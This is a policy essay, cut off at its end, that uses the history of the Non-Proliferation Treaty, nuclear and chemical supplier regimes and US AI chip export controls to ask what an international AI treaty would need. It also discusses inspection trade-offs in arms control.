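The United States and the Soviet Union couldn't agree on a text until they had settled a dispute over West Germany. The United States had proposed a NATO fleet of nuclear-armed ships with multinational crews, and the Soviet Union feared that this would give West Germans a share in controlling the weapons. President Johnson dropped the proposal to get the treaty. *Into the bargain*, a history of the negotiations, argues that he hoped an arms agreement would quiet domestic opposition to the Vietnam War.

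In August 1967 the superpowers presented identical drafts of the treaty to a disarmament committee in Geneva. Several countries that could have built a bomb objected. India wanted the nuclear powers to accept obligations of their own. West Germany and Italy worried about their nuclear industries and didn't want to bind themselves forever. A treaty without such countries would have been nearly useless, so they had some bargaining power. *Into the bargain* adds that simultaneous talks on a nuclear-free zone in Latin America helped the states without nuclear weapons get their preferences into the treaty.

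| Issue | Joint draft, August 1967 | Final treaty, 1968 |
|---|---|---|
| Peaceful technology | A right to develop it | Article IV also tells members that can help others to do so |
| Disarmament | A statement of intent in the preamble | Article VI obliges every member to negotiate in good faith |
| Duration | Unlimited | 25 years, after which members decide how long to extend it |
| Reviews | One conference after five years | More conferences, at five-year intervals, if most members want them |

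None of these changes removed the two classes. Article VI has no deadline and requires negotiations rather than cuts. In a 1996 opinion cited by the Russian diplomat Timerbaev, the International Court of Justice unanimously interpreted Article VI as a duty to complete disarmament negotiations as well as start them, but the Court couldn't enforce that duty.

The time limit may have been the most valuable addition. A follower that permanently gives up the option to build nuclear weapons has little left to bargain with if the leaders don't keep their promises, as the Soviet Union feared in 1946. After 25 years, the followers would have another chance to ask for concessions.

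The non-nuclear states also asked for protection against nuclear attack, but the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain promised only to seek action in the UN Security Council, where each had a veto. *Into the bargain* attributes this weak promise to the Vietnam War, which made the United States reluctant to take on new commitments.

### Inducements outside the treaty

The text offered every follower the same terms, although some had far more to give up than others. Verdier (2008), in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, models the treaty as a contract that the nuclear powers offer to pairs of local rivals. A state joins if

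a + d ≥ z − c

where a is the reward for joining, d is the penalty for staying out, z is the intensity of the state's rivalry with its neighbour, and c is the cost of building a bomb.

Suppose, in invented units, that a bomb costs 4 and the treaty offers a reward of 3 and a penalty of 1. Any state with a rivalry of up to 8 will join. A state with a rivalry of 10 needs another 2 to join, and one with a rivalry of 20 needs another 12. The nuclear powers could raise the reward for every state, but most of the increase would go to states that would have joined anyway. Verdier therefore expects the nuclear powers to make private offers to states with moderate rivalries, and to leave out and punish those that would cost too much to recruit.

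The history roughly fits this pattern. Mexico, Peru, Senegal and Morocco had little interest in nuclear weapons and ratified quickly, which gave them access to American fuel for research reactors. States in the middle group usually had an alliance, which reduces a state's need for a bomb and gives its protector support it can threaten to withdraw. When South Korea planned to buy a French plant that could extract plutonium from used fuel, the United States threatened to stop supplying a reactor under construction and promised to keep its troops in South Korea. South Korea dropped the purchase. Something similar happened in Taiwan in 1975–76.

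Verdier tested the argument using data on whether and when 157 countries ratified the treaty. In any given year, a country in a lasting rivalry with a neighbour was 41% less likely to ratify than a similar country without one. A defence guarantee from a superpower raised the ratification rate by 71%. American aid made little difference. Neither did the number of countries that had already joined, so there is no sign here that states ratified just to fit in.

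The result for guarantees is weaker than it looks, because it was statistically significant only when the analysis treated members of the Rio Pact separately. The pact ties Latin American countries to the United States, and its members ratified much more slowly than other states. Verdier has no ready explanation for this. The rates also describe only how soon states joined, and nearly all of them eventually did.

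### A bargain, a cartel or American pressure

In the usual account, the non-nuclear states agreed to forgo nuclear weapons in exchange for peaceful nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament. The treaty's text supports this account, as do the complaints these states still make when they think the nuclear powers have broken their promises.

Dane Swango objected in 2014 that civilian assistance was not part of the original bargain. The order of events supports him. The United States had been offering reactors and training under its Atoms for Peace programme since the 1950s, without asking recipients to join a treaty like the NPT. *International Nuclear Controls* (2021), a set of lecture notes from NuclearPolicy101, warns that people easily confuse that programme with the NPT. If countries could already get the technology, Article IV mostly reassured them that the treaty wouldn't take it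 away. The NPT would then be a weaker precedent than Stafford and Trager assume for a deal that gives a follower technology in exchange for staying out of a race.

Coe and Vaynman (2015) put more weight on collusion between the superpowers. The United States had learned from France, and the Soviet Union from China, that an ally with its own bomb becomes hard to manage. Neither wanted to press its allies to stay non-nuclear while its rival armed its own, so they enforced the rule together. In Coe and Vaynman's account the bargain still matters, because the superpowers could coerce a few states only if most complied willingly. Joint enforcement also gives followers a reason to comply that is unrelated to reactors, since a state can more safely do without the bomb if it expects the great powers to stop its neighbours from getting one.

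Coe and Vaynman support this with records of the treaty negotiations and data on how the superpowers reacted to states that stayed out or cheated. Some followers saw it the same way at the time. The West German chancellor, Kurt Georg Kiesinger, spoke in 1967 of "atomic complicity" between Washington and Moscow.

The historian Leopoldo Nuti thinks they overlook the wider setting. In his review, part of Maddux (2017), *Article Review Forum 68*, he argues that the Soviet Union mainly feared a West German bomb, and that the superpowers reached an agreement because they had achieved strategic parity and could destroy each other. On this view, the superpowers would have been less willing to collude while one was far ahead.

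Collusion also had limits. When the United States wanted Pakistan's help against the Soviet Union in Afghanistan, it set aside its objections to Pakistan's nuclear programme "for the time being", in the words of Harold Brown, the defence secretary. Reviewers in the same forum describe research by Or Rabinowitz and Nicholas Miller showing that when Israel, South Africa and Pakistan pursued nuclear weapons anyway, American officials pressed them to hide their weapons and not to test them.

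In *The Hegemon's Tool Kit*, as NTI summarises it, Rebecca Davis Gibbons argues that most states support the non-proliferation regime because of decades of painstaking American effort, using many kinds of persuasion. Bell and colleagues (2023) similarly point to the United States' military and economic power and its strength in civilian nuclear energy. They add that agreement among American politicians made the country's promises believable over many years.

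American motives went beyond world safety. A 1992 planning document quoted by American Affairs warned that unchecked proliferation might tempt Germany and Japan to build nuclear weapons, which could lead them to compete globally with the United States.

Pressure of this kind is hard to measure because it works best when countries never have to impose sanctions. A government that expects sanctions may never start a weapons programme, so a researcher who counts only imposed sanctions will find mostly failures. An H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable credits Miller with showing where to look for this hidden effect.

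The three accounts overlap and differ mainly over which factor was indispensable. In Verdier's figures, the rate of ratification more than doubled after 1991, when the United States had no equal. This fits Gibbons's account, but the end of the Cold War also calmed many local rivalries. American pressure can't explain why Eastern European countries joined around 1970, since they were under Soviet protection and control. It is hard to see how the treaty could have worked in its first two decades without both superpowers. Technology alone seems the weakest explanation for states that could build a bomb.

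### Why some capable states joined and others refused

West Germany had promised its allies in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons on its territory, and it had American protection. It still disliked the treaty, partly because foreign inspectors might learn its industrial secrets. It signed in 1969, a few weeks after Willy Brandt became chancellor and began to improve relations with the Soviet bloc. It did not ratify the treaty until 1975, after European governments had secured a role for their own nuclear inspectorate.

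Japan signed the treaty in 1970 and ratified it in 1976. It too had American protection, and it wanted inspections no harsher than Europe's. Kaplow (2022), in *Signing Away the Bomb*, argues that governments watch how well the regime is working and become more likely to comply after years with few violations. He finds this reasoning in Japan's debates about nuclear weapons. Japan also kept the means to reverse its decision. It owns more than 40 tonnes of separated plutonium, though most of it is stored abroad.

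Sweden had no alliance. In 1963 its prime minister, Tage Erlander, told the Americans that Sweden could build a bomb quickly but didn't want to, and that its choice would depend on whether West Germany got one. He hoped a great-power agreement would spare his government the decision. Sweden most wanted restraint from another follower, West Germany, although Verdier treats Sweden as a state for which the treaty itself was enough.

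Ukraine had about 1,900 long-range Soviet warheads on its territory when it became independent in 1991, although Moscow kept control over their use. It joined the treaty in 1994 as a state without nuclear weapons. In return it received reactor fuel, American money, and a promise by the United States, Britain and Russia to respect its borders. Russia broke that promise in 2014 and invaded on a much larger scale in 2022. The United States and Britain had not promised to defend Ukraine militarily, so its protection was much weaker than what West Germany got from its alliance. Even so, a government asked to give up a powerful technology today will probably consider what happened to Ukraine.

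After China's first nuclear test in 1964, India asked for protection but got no firm guarantee. The treaty would have permanently placed India in a lower class than China. India refused to sign, tested a device in 1974, and tested weapons in 1998. In Verdier's terms, its rivalry was too intense for the rewards on offer to persuade it to join. Indian leaders also objected in principle to having two classes, an objection Verdier's model leaves out.

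Favourable terms are not always enough to bring a strong state into a treaty. France and China already had nuclear weapons and could have joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty as privileged members from the start, but neither joined until 1992. China called the treaty a superpower plot, and France said it would behave as if it had signed. When they did join, their terms had not changed, and they did not have to give up any warheads. Both had built their arsenals partly to be less dependent on a superpower, and they may have been unwilling to endorse a regime that the superpowers had designed.

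### Does membership restrain anyone?

States choose whether to join the treaty, so if members build fewer nuclear weapons, the treaty may have restrained them, or it may have attracted states that never wanted such weapons. Of 13 earlier statistical studies, six found less proliferation among members, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

In 2016, Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to address the problem. They estimated how likely each country was to ratify the treaty in each year, then paired cases that looked very similar except that one country had joined and the other hadn't. In these pairs, the estimated chance that a country was pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65% outside the treaty and 1.14% inside it.

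*Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), calls this the most credible statistical answer so far, but also explains why it remains uncertain. Governments that want a bomb hide the fact, so the pairs may differ in ways that no dataset records, though such a difference would have to be quite large to reverse the finding. There are also few cases of proliferation, and researchers disagree about when secret programmes began and ended. The treaty probably reduces the number of weapons programmes, but the sixfold figure could easily be too high.

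The peaceful nuclear help that the treaty promises may undermine its purpose. In 2009 Fuhrmann found that countries receiving such help were more likely to start weapons programmes, especially if they also faced military threats. The same year, Matthew Kroenig found a similar danger with sensitive help, such as plants for making weapons-grade material. Countries that secretly want a bomb have more reason to ask for help, so not all of the link is causal. But peaceful help did contribute to India's 1974 test, which used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use.

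According to an endorsement of Kaplow's book, Kaplow similarly concludes that the treaty has slowed proliferation but has also helped countries get close to a bomb without building one. The exchange can still be worthwhile for a leading state, because it would rather face twenty states that could build a weapon in a year or two than ten that already have one.

### Permanence, exit and protest

The treaty's original 25-year term ended in 1995. A majority of members could have chosen another fixed term, which would have kept the nuclear powers under pressure. Instead, after heavy American lobbying, they extended the treaty indefinitely without a vote. In exchange, the members without nuclear weapons got stronger treaty reviews, a call for a nuclear test ban by 1996, and a resolution supporting a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction.

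The test ban has never entered into force, and the Middle Eastern zone doesn't exist. An essay from the American Academy of Arts & Sciences lists disregard for the 1995 package among the challenges to the regime, and blames states with and without nuclear weapons. The states without nuclear weapons had again made a lasting concession in return for promises, and this time the treaty had no expiry date that they could use as leverage.

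North Korea is the only member to have left. It joined in 1985, when it had Soviet protection and hoped for Soviet reactors. Verdier argues that its weapons programme sped up as that protection became less credible in the late 1980s and ended in 1991. North Korea announced its exit in January 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The case is consistent with the statistics on guarantees. If protection persuades a state to give up weapons, losing that protection can lead it to seek them. North Korea had also been cheating while a member, so its exit made public a decision it had largely taken already.

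Other followers stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty but protested. In 2017, 122 states adopted a separate treaty that bans nuclear weapons for all its members, largely out of frustration with slow progress under Article VI. No nuclear-armed state has joined it. The followers could write a treaty with a single class of member, but they had nothing to offer that would persuade the leaders to join.

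The NPT's latest review conference ended in New York on 22 May 2026 without an agreed document, the third failure in a row. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that an important reason was a draft sentence saying Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Diplomats said the United States insisted on keeping it. Iran rejected it, and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on Iranian nuclear sites that were under international inspection. The conference president, Do Hung Viet, who called a third failure "disastrous for this regime", never put the text to the members.

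Goodman (2026) takes a narrower view in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*. He notes that the 2015 and 2022 conferences also deadlocked over a single regional issue, and concludes that these meetings shouldn't focus on such issues. But Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, still finds divisions over the treaty's three main subjects: disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses. A failed conference doesn't cancel any member's obligations, and members expressed support for the treaty throughout.

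A second withdrawal would be more serious. On 23 November Parlamentskaya Gazeta's *Fars* (2026) reported that the head of the Iranian parliament's national security committee said parliament was ready to pass an exit law quickly if the country's leaders decided to leave. Iran's complaint concerns the core of the treaty's bargain. The international inspectorate had found Iran in breach of its obligations, but other followers could still conclude that accepting inspections doesn't protect a state from attack by a nuclear power.

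### What an AI version would need

An AI treaty modeled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty would let a few states build the most powerful systems while the rest promised not to. The leading states would have to agree to keep others out. The United States and the Soviet Union did so in the middle of the Cold War, which is encouraging for the United States and China, who also trust each other little. But each Cold War superpower had seen an ally become harder to control once it had the bomb, and the United States and China have had no comparable experience with AI. And as long as Chinese companies give away strong models, a country that the United States excludes can use those instead. If Nuti is right about parity, the two powers might cooperate more readily as the gap between them closes.

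Followers would also have to value what they received. For most countries this is the easier condition, because they have no frontier AI project to give up and would resemble Mexico in 1968 more than India. But a promise of access to models is worth less when anyone can download a good one for free. Protection might be worth more, since it seems to have mattered more than technology in the nuclear case. But nobody has yet worked out what an AI guarantee would cover, or why a follower should believe it after Russia broke its 1994 assurances to Ukraine. States that hold part of the chip supply chain could ask for changes to the text, as West Germany and Italy did with the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

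The hardest condition to meet is a clear line between the forbidden capability and the permitted one, and even nuclear technology lacks a perfectly clean one. The centrifuges that enrich uranium to the few per cent that most reactors need can also enrich it to the roughly 90% used in bombs. Members have long argued about which civilian work the treaty allows. Slides by NuclearPolicy101 (2025) describe a permissive reading under which suppliers can't refuse help until it is clear that the recipient will use it for weapons. Cleary, in *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel Making*, writes that the United States has traditionally neither accepted nor denied that Article IV includes a right to make nuclear fuel.

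A country can generate nuclear power with imported fuel without ever owning centrifuges to enrich uranium. With general-purpose AI, however, the same model may both write a hospital's software and find ways to break into it, and a user can switch between the two by changing the instructions.

Overlap between peaceful and military work can make it easier for a state to back down. Pauly (2021) argues in *Deniability in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* that a state caught working on a bomb is more likely to stop if it can claim that the work was always peaceful, because it avoids looking weak at home. A government that halted a suspicious AI project could make the same claim. But its rivals would first have to recognise the project as suspicious, which is much harder when every large data centre has a legitimate use.

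A treaty could instead restrict who trains frontier models. A few states would train them under agreed rules, and other states could use the results, much as some countries buy reactor fuel that others make. The comparison fails if the supplier hands over the model itself, because used fuel can be returned, but a customer can copy a model and train it further for purposes its maker prohibited. If the supplier sold only access, customer states would depend on it for a technology used throughout their economies, a much larger sacrifice than the one West Germany feared over its reactors.

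## Control of supplies as pressure to join

A state may sign an agreement it dislikes because its suppliers would otherwise cut it off. States that control an essential input can therefore make staying out worse for everyone else without changing the agreement's terms.

### Joining because the others will go ahead

Gruber (2000) argues in *Ruling the world* that some states join voluntary arrangements even though they end up worse off than before. The publisher's summary, which the bookseller Bokreolen reproduces, attributes this to the winners' "go-it-alone power", meaning that many of them would still benefit if the losers stayed out.

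Suppose a state values having no arrangement at 5, joining one at 4, and being left out of one at 2, in invented units. It would prefer that no arrangement exist. But if other states create one anyway, it must choose between 4 and 2, so it joins.

Gruber applies this argument to European monetary union and the North American Free Trade Agreement. The United States and Canada already had a trade agreement when Mexico asked for one in 1990. Gruber argues that Mexico feared losing sales and investment to Canada, and would have preferred that its neighbours had never made a deal.

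An arms agreement is harder than a trade agreement to start with only some countries. Two countries that cut tariffs can gain even if a third stays out, but two that limit their AI may lose if a capable third keeps building. To go ahead without that rival, they would need a way to slow its AI development, such as control of a supply it needs and can't make itself.

### Four supplier groups

Exporters of sensitive technology have formed several groups that agree on common lists of goods to control. None of the four below is a treaty, and each member applies the lists through its own laws.

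| Group | What members control | Who belongs | What an outsider loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoCom, 1949–1994 | Arms, nuclear items and advanced industrial goods | 17 states: most of NATO, Japan and Australia | Communist states lost access to much Western machinery and electronics |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group, from 1975 | Nuclear fuel, reactors and related equipment | 48 states, including the United States, Russia and China | Most nuclear trade, unless it opens all its nuclear sites to inspection |
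| Missile Technology Control Regime, from 1987 | Missiles, drones and their parts | 35 states, including Russia but not China | Help with large rockets, including some used to launch satellites |
| Wassenaar Arrangement, from 1996 | Conventional arms and dual-use goods, including chips | 42 states, including Russia but not China | Nothing automatically, because each member decides its own exports |

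CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, was the strictest of the export control regimes. Exceptions needed unanimous consent, so any member could block another's sale. A 1951 law also let the United States cut off aid to countries that shipped strategic goods to the Soviet bloc. Even so, companies in Japan and Norway sold the Soviet Union equipment in the early 1980s that helped it make quieter submarine propellers. CoCom slowed the Soviet Union down but put little pressure on it to join any agreement, because no particular commitment would have ended the embargo.

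The Nuclear Suppliers Group comes closer to Gruber's mechanism. Its founders, who included the Soviet Union, began meeting after India's 1974 nuclear test. Since 1992 the group has generally required a country without recognised nuclear weapons to open all its nuclear sites to inspectors before it can buy reactors or fuel. A country could still refuse to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it would lose much of its nuclear trade.

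Some countries responded by making their own supplies. After the United States tightened its nuclear export law in 1978, Argentina secretly built a uranium enrichment plant, which it revealed in 1983. It joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty only in 1995, after military rule had ended and its rivalry with Brazil had eased. Those changes probably influenced its decision to join more than the lost supplies did.

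The Wassenaar Arrangement replaced CoCom after the Cold War and admitted Russia. Members cannot veto one another's exports, but they update the control lists by consensus, so any member can block a change. This makes it hard to use the lists to keep a technology from a member. Since the invasion of Ukraine, Russia has blocked many updates, and other members have coordinated new controls on chips and quantum computers outside the group.

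### India's exemption

India spent more than three decades under nuclear trade restrictions. These contributed to a uranium shortage, and by 2008 India's reactors were running at about half their capacity. But India had also learned to build its own reactors, and it still refused to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

The United States then wanted India as a partner, partly to balance China. In September 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group agreed to let its members engage in nuclear trade with India. India promised to open 14 of its 22 power reactors to inspection and repeated its pledge not to conduct nuclear tests. It kept its weapons, and the other eight reactors stayed closed to inspectors. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand could each have blocked the decision, and they held out almost to the end before giving way after heavy American lobbying.

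The group had waived its main rule for the country whose nuclear test had led to the group's creation. Pakistan wanted the same exemption and didn't get it, but China sold it more reactors anyway. India's size and usefulness help explain the difference, and so does its record. Supporters of the exemption pointed out that India had not passed on weapons technology, whereas a network run by the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan had sold it to Libya, Iran and North Korea.

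India's case suggests that supply pressure works poorly against large states. If a country can go without the supplies for long enough, its suppliers may come to want something else from it more than they want it to join. India can buy from members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group but has no say in the group's rules, because China has opposed its bid for membership on the ground that it should first sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

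### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, applies the same rules to every member. All must destroy their chemical weapons and accept inspections. The convention also puts pressure on other states to join by restricting which chemicals members can send them. Members may never send non-members the most dangerous chemicals it lists. Since 2000, they have also been barred from sending non-members a second group, which includes ingredients for both nerve agents and ordinary industrial products. Any state recognised as eligible can escape these restrictions by joining.

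This put pressure on the United States, which had helped to write the treaty. In September 1996 its supporters in the Senate postponed a vote they expected to lose. The next month Hungary became the 65th state to ratify, which meant the treaty would take effect in 180 days with or without the United States. American chemical companies warned that they could lose up to $600 million a year in exports if the country stayed out. The government would also have missed its place on the treaty's first executive council. The Senate approved the treaty by 74 votes to 26, five days before it took effect.

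This looks like Gruber's mechanism applied to a superpower, since the other members had made the old status quo unavailable. But the trade penalty was only part of why the United States joined. President Clinton made concessions to Republican senators, who attached 28 conditions. The United States had also decided in the 1980s to destroy most of its chemical weapons, so it gave up little by joining. A threat to exports would probably have much less influence on a government that wanted to keep the weapon in question.

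Other countries' decisions support the same conclusion. Membership rose from 87 states when the treaty took effect to about 140 by the end of 2000 and 193 today, although many of the newcomers traded few of the restricted chemicals. Egypt, Israel and North Korea have stayed out despite the trade restrictions on non-members. Syria joined in 2013 because the United States threatened air strikes, and inspectors later found gaps in its declaration.

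Taiwan faces the trade restrictions too, although it isn't allowed to join. An AI treaty that copied the clause without an exception for Taiwan would bar its members from buying Taiwanese chips.

### American rules on AI chips

The United States has restricted sales of its most powerful AI chips to China since October 2022, though it has revised several times which chips it allows. Chinese companies could still rent such chips from data centres abroad. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department announced a rule to stop this on 16 November 2026, which took effect three days later.

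Accounts differ on which data centres the American rule on AI chip exports covers. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, describes limits on exports to data centres in countries under American arms embargoes, such as China and Iran. CNN, as relayed in ChinaTechNews.com's *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026), says the rule covers data centres that sell "significant volumes" of computing to companies from those countries. The second account better fits the rule's stated purpose of stopping companies headquartered in "countries of concern" from training advanced models on American chips.

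The rule also requires licences to sell advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where American officials see a higher risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies have 90 days to get a licence or stop selling to these countries.

American officials had reason to think the older rules were letting restricted chips through. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). The firm also counts $12.58 billion of cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since the new rule, so the restrictions are costing suppliers money too.

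### Recruiting the other suppliers

American controls would achieve much less if Chinese chipmakers could buy their equipment elsewhere. The Dutch government has never let ASML sell China its extreme ultraviolet machines, and in 2023 the Netherlands and Japan began requiring licences for other advanced chipmaking tools.

The United States had acted first, and it could press its allies because it claims authority over some foreign-made products that contain or depend on American technology. In December 2024 it extended this authority to more chipmaking equipment but exempted countries with similar controls of their own, including Japan and the Netherlands. Allies could therefore keep control of their companies' exports by adopting rules close to the American ones. This was a milder version of the choice Mexico faced, and it helped Washington that the allies had a clear way to avoid the penalty.

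Pax Silica, a broader coalition, began in December 2025. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* (2026) describes it as an American effort to gather trusted partners and compete with China over the supply chains behind AI. India was not among the first members, and the Carnegie Endowment (2026) records worries there that it had missed a chance to shape chip supply chains. India was invited in January and signed at an AI summit soon afterwards. The European Commission signed for the EU in June, as it announced in *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026).

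India's worry fits Gruber's argument, but Pax Silica has little power over outsiders so far. On 15 November the United States and nine partners signed a further declaration in San Francisco, promising to protect sensitive technology from unauthorised transfer. The declaration creates no treaty obligations or automatic trade bans, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). The signatories planned five working groups. The State Department had earlier announced a $250 million fund for Pax Silica, but Bureaucracy Times could not establish how much of that money Congress had approved or the department had spent (*Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains*, 2026).

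The Netherlands isn't among the ten signatories, although the Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* lists it as a member of the alliance and the Dutch company ASML controls the part of the supply chain that is hardest to replace. Singapore did sign, but the next day the Commerce Department put it on the list of countries that need licences for advanced chips. Joining the coalition evidently doesn't guarantee easier access to the supplies it controls, which gives other states less reason to join.

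### The case for controls and China's objection

The American security argument is that an adversary with enough advanced chips could train models for hacking, weapons design and war. Dodge and Hochberg would restrict what goes into AI, including chips, factory tools, cloud access and skilled people, because they think governments can't inspect or cap a technology with so many uses. They admit that enforcement is poor. Their examples include three men charged in Singapore over servers containing restricted chips, and at least eleven Chinese organisations that sought access to such chips through cloud services.

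Chinese officials and state media describe the same measures as an attempt to monopolise AI. Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) calls the signatories an "exclusive small circle" and argues that shutting China out will raise costs, slow innovation and lose their companies a market. It adds that a few countries can't set limits on AI for all of humanity. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on November 12, 2026* (2026) quotes Mao telling the BBC that China's progress relied on "independent innovation and open cooperation", and accusing the United States of inventing spy stories as a pretext for restrictions. China has also set up a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. In Global Times' *China to work with all parties to ensure AI delivers sustainable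 value* (2026), an assistant foreign minister warns that letting a few countries and companies monopolise AI resources would widen the gap between rich and poor.

SemiAnalysis's figures give some support to the complaint about cost, and the complaint about exclusion resembles India's old objection to the two classes of nuclear state. But China, too, restricts supplies to put pressure on others. In June 2026 it banned exports of dual-use goods to ten American organisations after the United States added Chinese firms to a list of military companies, according to China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM, 2026). China also refines most of the world's rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and some chipmaking equipment.

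Segal notes that large AI companies could cut weaker states off from data, computing power or models in a dispute over taxes or content rules. Countries outside both camps may therefore want to depend less on either power, even if neither government has threatened them.

### Controls as something to trade

If the United States wants China to accept limits on AI, it could offer to relax its export controls in return. In November 2025, the United States suspended for a year a rule extending its restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, and in exchange China suspended new restrictions on rare earths for a year. Neither government accepted any limit on its AI in that exchange.

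In Aarne and Petrie's model, the pressure has mixed effects. In the earlier example, winning is worth 1.5, losing is worth 0, racing carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, and the leader has an 80% chance of winning. Suppose chip controls raise that chance to 90%.

| | Without controls | With controls |
|---|---|---|
| Value of racing to the leader | 1.08 | 1.215 |
| Value of racing to the follower | 0.27 | 0.135 |
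| Smallest concession the leader would accept | 0.08 | 0.215 |
| Largest concession the follower would make | 0.73 | 0.865 |
| Danger above which the leader accepts equal terms | 17% | 26% |

Under supply controls, the follower would concede more, but the leader would also demand more. The range of possible deals shifts in the leader's favour without widening, and the leader has to see more danger before it accepts equal terms. Controls can widen the range if they cost both sides money and the agreement would lift them, because ending those costs is an extra gain from signing.

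The American chip rules do not currently specify any AI commitment that would give China access to the restricted chips. By contrast, a country can find out what it must do to buy reactors from members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, or restricted chemicals from members of the Chemical Weapons Convention. Because the chip rules, like CoCom's embargo, lack such terms, China has little reason to accept limits on AI to escape the restrictions.

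The November rule took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the two still agreed there that humans should control major military decisions involving AI. New controls therefore don't rule out a modest political understanding, but nothing suggests they produced this one.

### Self-sufficiency

A supplier's leverage lasts only while the customer can't make the product itself. China was trying to make its own chips before the American restrictions, and its 2015 plan, *Made in China 2025*, named semiconductors as a priority. But the restrictions gave its companies a much stronger reason to buy from Chinese suppliers.

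Huawei shows how this can happen. In 2020 the United States cut it off from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that made its most advanced chips. Three years later Huawei released a phone with a fairly advanced chip made in China by SMIC. Huawei is now China's leading maker of AI chips, though it still lags far behind Nvidia. Some of its progress came from foreign chips and memory that it had stockpiled or obtained through intermediaries.

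The Chinese AI company DeepSeek provides evidence for both effects. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. His engineers responded by using weaker Nvidia chips very efficiently. The model they released in January 2025 reportedly cost less than $6 million to train, though that figure covered only a final training run. Later that year, the *Financial Times* reported that DeepSeek had tried to train a new model on Huawei chips, run into technical problems, and gone back to Nvidia chips for training while using Huawei's to run the model. The restrictions slowed DeepSeek down but gave Huawei an important customer.

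The Chinese government may value American chips less than Chinese companies do. When the United States allowed Nvidia to resume selling a weakened chip in 2025, Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying it. The scale of chip smuggling and of renting chips abroad suggests that many of these companies still want the best American chips. An offer to lift the export controls could therefore appeal to DeepSeek but fail to persuade Xi, who would have to weigh it against the risk of China becoming dependent on American chips again.

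Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that Western control over these inputs has a half-life of five to ten years, and think good enforcement could make it ten. These estimates deserve caution because Dodge and Hochberg disclose that an AI model wrote most of the section containing them. But forecasts also put Huawei's output far below Nvidia's in 2028, so the leverage probably won't vanish soon.

If the American lead in chips is shrinking, the United States would get more for relaxing its controls now than in several years. Relaxing them would also be risky, because the United States can't recall chips it has sold, and China could keep developing its own while using them. If China let Huawei and SMIC decline in return for access to Nvidia's chips, a later American president could cut off that access again. China would therefore have good reason to keep building its own industry whatever the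 United States offered.

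## What inspections reveal to a rival

A government might accept limits on AI to escape a dangerous race or to regain access to chips, but its rival would still want proof that it was complying. Inspectors who gather that proof may also learn what to steal, where to strike, or how weak the inspected state is. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, call this the transparency–security trade-off and argue that it is the main reason states rarely agree to limit their weapons.

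### A lower and an upper limit on openness

In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state may secretly arm while the other watches. Each round of secret work costs k and has a chance λ of producing a new weapon, which then becomes known at once. If a round fails, the watching state detects the attempt with probability τ. Cheating that comes to light ends the deal. S is what the deal saves the two states together by sparing them an arms race or a war, and G is what the cheat gains from having the weapon instead of facing punishment without it. Leaving out the discount for time, a deal can deter cheating if

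(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λG − k

Suppose, in invented units, S is 10, G is 40 and k is 1. If each round has a 10% chance of success, the watching state must detect at least 22% of failed attempts. If the chance of success is 20%, the minimum rises to 62.5%. These detection rates set the lower limit on openness. A state can sometimes reach them with its own satellites and spies, but otherwise its rival has to let inspectors in.

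Inspectors who check a base for banned missiles may also learn how to attack it. Beyond a certain level of openness, the inspecting state would gain more by exploiting such knowledge in a war or an arms race than by keeping the deal. The inspected state expects this, so it refuses to open up that far.

If detection must reach 40% to deter cheating, and the inspecting state would start to exploit what it learns once detection passes 60%, any level in between can support a deal. If deterrence instead requires 70%, no level works, even though both states would be better off with an agreement.

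Coe and Vaynman find that if inspections revealed nothing of military value, a deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat. With good enough monitoring, the watching state would notice cheating immediately and could respond as it would have without a deal. It would lose nothing by trying a deal, and both states would save the cost of arming.

This result depends on how fast the watching state can react. Coe and Vaynman assume rounds are short, so a state can do little arming in any one of them. If a round in the example had a 30% chance of success, even perfect monitoring wouldn't deter cheating.

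### Iraq and the interwar powers

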